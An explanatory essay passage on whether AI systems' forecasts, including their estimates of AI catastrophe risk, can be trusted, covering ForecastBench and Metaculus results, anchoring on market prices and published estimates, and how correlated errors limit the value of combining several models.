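How seriously to take AIRO depends partly on how well AI forecasts other events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions about the near future. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters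 on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference as large as the observed one would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. But such a test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy. FRI notes that the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that its method of comparing their old scores with new AI scores becomes less reliable over time.

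Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated little. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, which makes them more accurate. Good Judgment also thinks too many questions are about things like sports results and temperatures, where looking up data helps more than judgement does. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum copy of the October post objected instead that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model, because medians are usually more accurate than individuals.

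Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by running new contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, so 0.26 points means that the ratio differed from 1 by about a quarter of one per cent. Chance could easily explain this lead (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

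Results from a competition open to anyone are similar. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in late August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

This evidence suggests that good AI systems and good human forecasters are about equally accurate on short-range questions. But it provides little information about whether either can distinguish a 0.01% probability from a 0.1% one, because accuracy at that level barely affects average scores.

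The closest evidence is *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which analysed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. On half of these questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Relative to the market, the average entry's Brier loss was 0.035 worse on near-certain questions than on the most uncertain ones. Giving 20% to an event with a 1% chance adds a similar amount, 0.036, to a forecaster's expected loss. Many of the entries were weak, and among the best 90 the gap was only 0.013. The market is also easier to beat when it is uncertain, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the entries did poorly on near-certain questions, and this evidence covers probabilities far larger than AIRO's 0.01%.

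### What a model does with someone else's number

ForecastBench also contains something close to an anchoring experiment. FRI gives its own baseline models the same market questions twice, once with the market's price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared the two sets of answers on an index where higher scores are better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecast | Index score |
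|---|---|
| Models without the price | 51.5 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |

The models relied heavily on the price, which made them much more accurate, but copying it exactly would have made them more accurate still. Good Judgment cites an earlier FRI analysis that found an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given.

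A market price is good evidence, so relying on one isn't anchoring in the sense of an irrational mistake. But a published estimate of AI risk appears in a prompt or a search result in much the same way, without a track record to justify relying on it. The experiment doesn't show whether models can distinguish between the two.

The best systems may do more than copy market prices. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none demonstrably did better after correcting for the number of tests. But that comparison used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the prompts contained a price from ten days earlier. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the older price, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a market's 36% seemed "about right".

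Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In explaining one forecast, the system said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI at one point put it below 90%. Rates were cut, but one result can't show which forecaster was better calibrated.

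Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, using a question taken word for word from a survey of AI researchers. The models had no web access, but published estimates would still influence them because models also learn from those estimates in training.

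| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' median was twice the survey's, so they clearly weren't just repeating it. Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train models to behave. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Setting a model to reason for longer barely changed its estimate. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models identify dangers that others miss, or that they were trained on different texts.

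AIRO's models can be influenced by earlier estimates both in their training data and in their web searches. A search for the probability of an AI catastrophe quickly turns up figures from the XPT, Ord's book or FRI's expert panel. For a catastrophe by 2100, AIRO's medians of 12.3% for AI and 19% for any cause are very close to the XPT experts' 12% and 20% from 2022, and much further from the newer panel's 5% and 10%. This may be a coincidence. The sources each model lists could show whether it retrieved the XPT results, but not whether it was influenced by XPT results in its training data. Unless FRI excludes its own pages from the searches, a model could also retrieve AIRO's previous forecasts, and each forecast could then anchor the next.

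Warning a model about these errors may not help. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. A warning about anchoring left accuracy almost unchanged and moved forecasts slightly closer to 50%, which for a rare event means a higher estimate. A warning about overconfidence made no difference to accuracy. However, the questions didn't include other people's estimates that could have anchored the models, so the study tested the warning more than anchoring itself.

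Researchers could run a better experiment cheaply by giving a model an article about FRI's expert panel, with the real figure of 2% in half of the runs and a false figure of 0.2% in the other half. If the model's average estimate for 2050 differed almost tenfold between the two versions, the model would be copying the figure. The same model could take part hundreds of times because it can start each run with no memory of the others, whereas people remember the first version of a question when they see the second.

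### How many opinions are four models worth?

The median of four forecasts is most useful when the forecasters make different mistakes. AIRO's models come from two companies, learned from much of the same text and can read the same web pages. If forecasters' errors are equally large and the correlation between any two is ρ, then averaging n forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

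effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four models count as four independent ones only if their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.6, and with 0.8 as about 1.2. At 0.8, even Kauk's 241 models would count as only 1.25. Nobody knows the correlation for catastrophe forecasts, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answers. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 show that two models from the same company can disagree substantially, but they could still share an error, since both estimates would be far too high if the true risk were 0.1%.

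Close agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Kauk found that models released since March 2026 agree more closely than older ones (a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5). The newer models may be converging on the truth, or their developers may be using increasingly similar data and methods.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, studied how to combine 15 models' answers to questions from a prediction market. Combining the answers did not remove the models' overconfidence. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the mean answer had a Brier loss of 0.313 and the median 0.343. Answering 50% every time would have done better, with a loss of 0.25. The models had no web access, so they lacked recent news, but a forecaster who knows that little should stay near 50%.

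A formula fitted to 160 earlier questions did better, with a loss of 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and the weights had almost nothing to do with how accurate each model was. For nine of the 15 models, a higher forecast lowered the combined forecast. This suggests that adding a model that makes unusual mistakes can help a group more than adding another good model that makes the usual mistakes. But fitting such weights takes many questions with known answers, and 160 questions about ordinary events can't show which models make unusual mistakes about extinction.

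Adding more models to a team can make its forecasts worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, the team of ten top bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.
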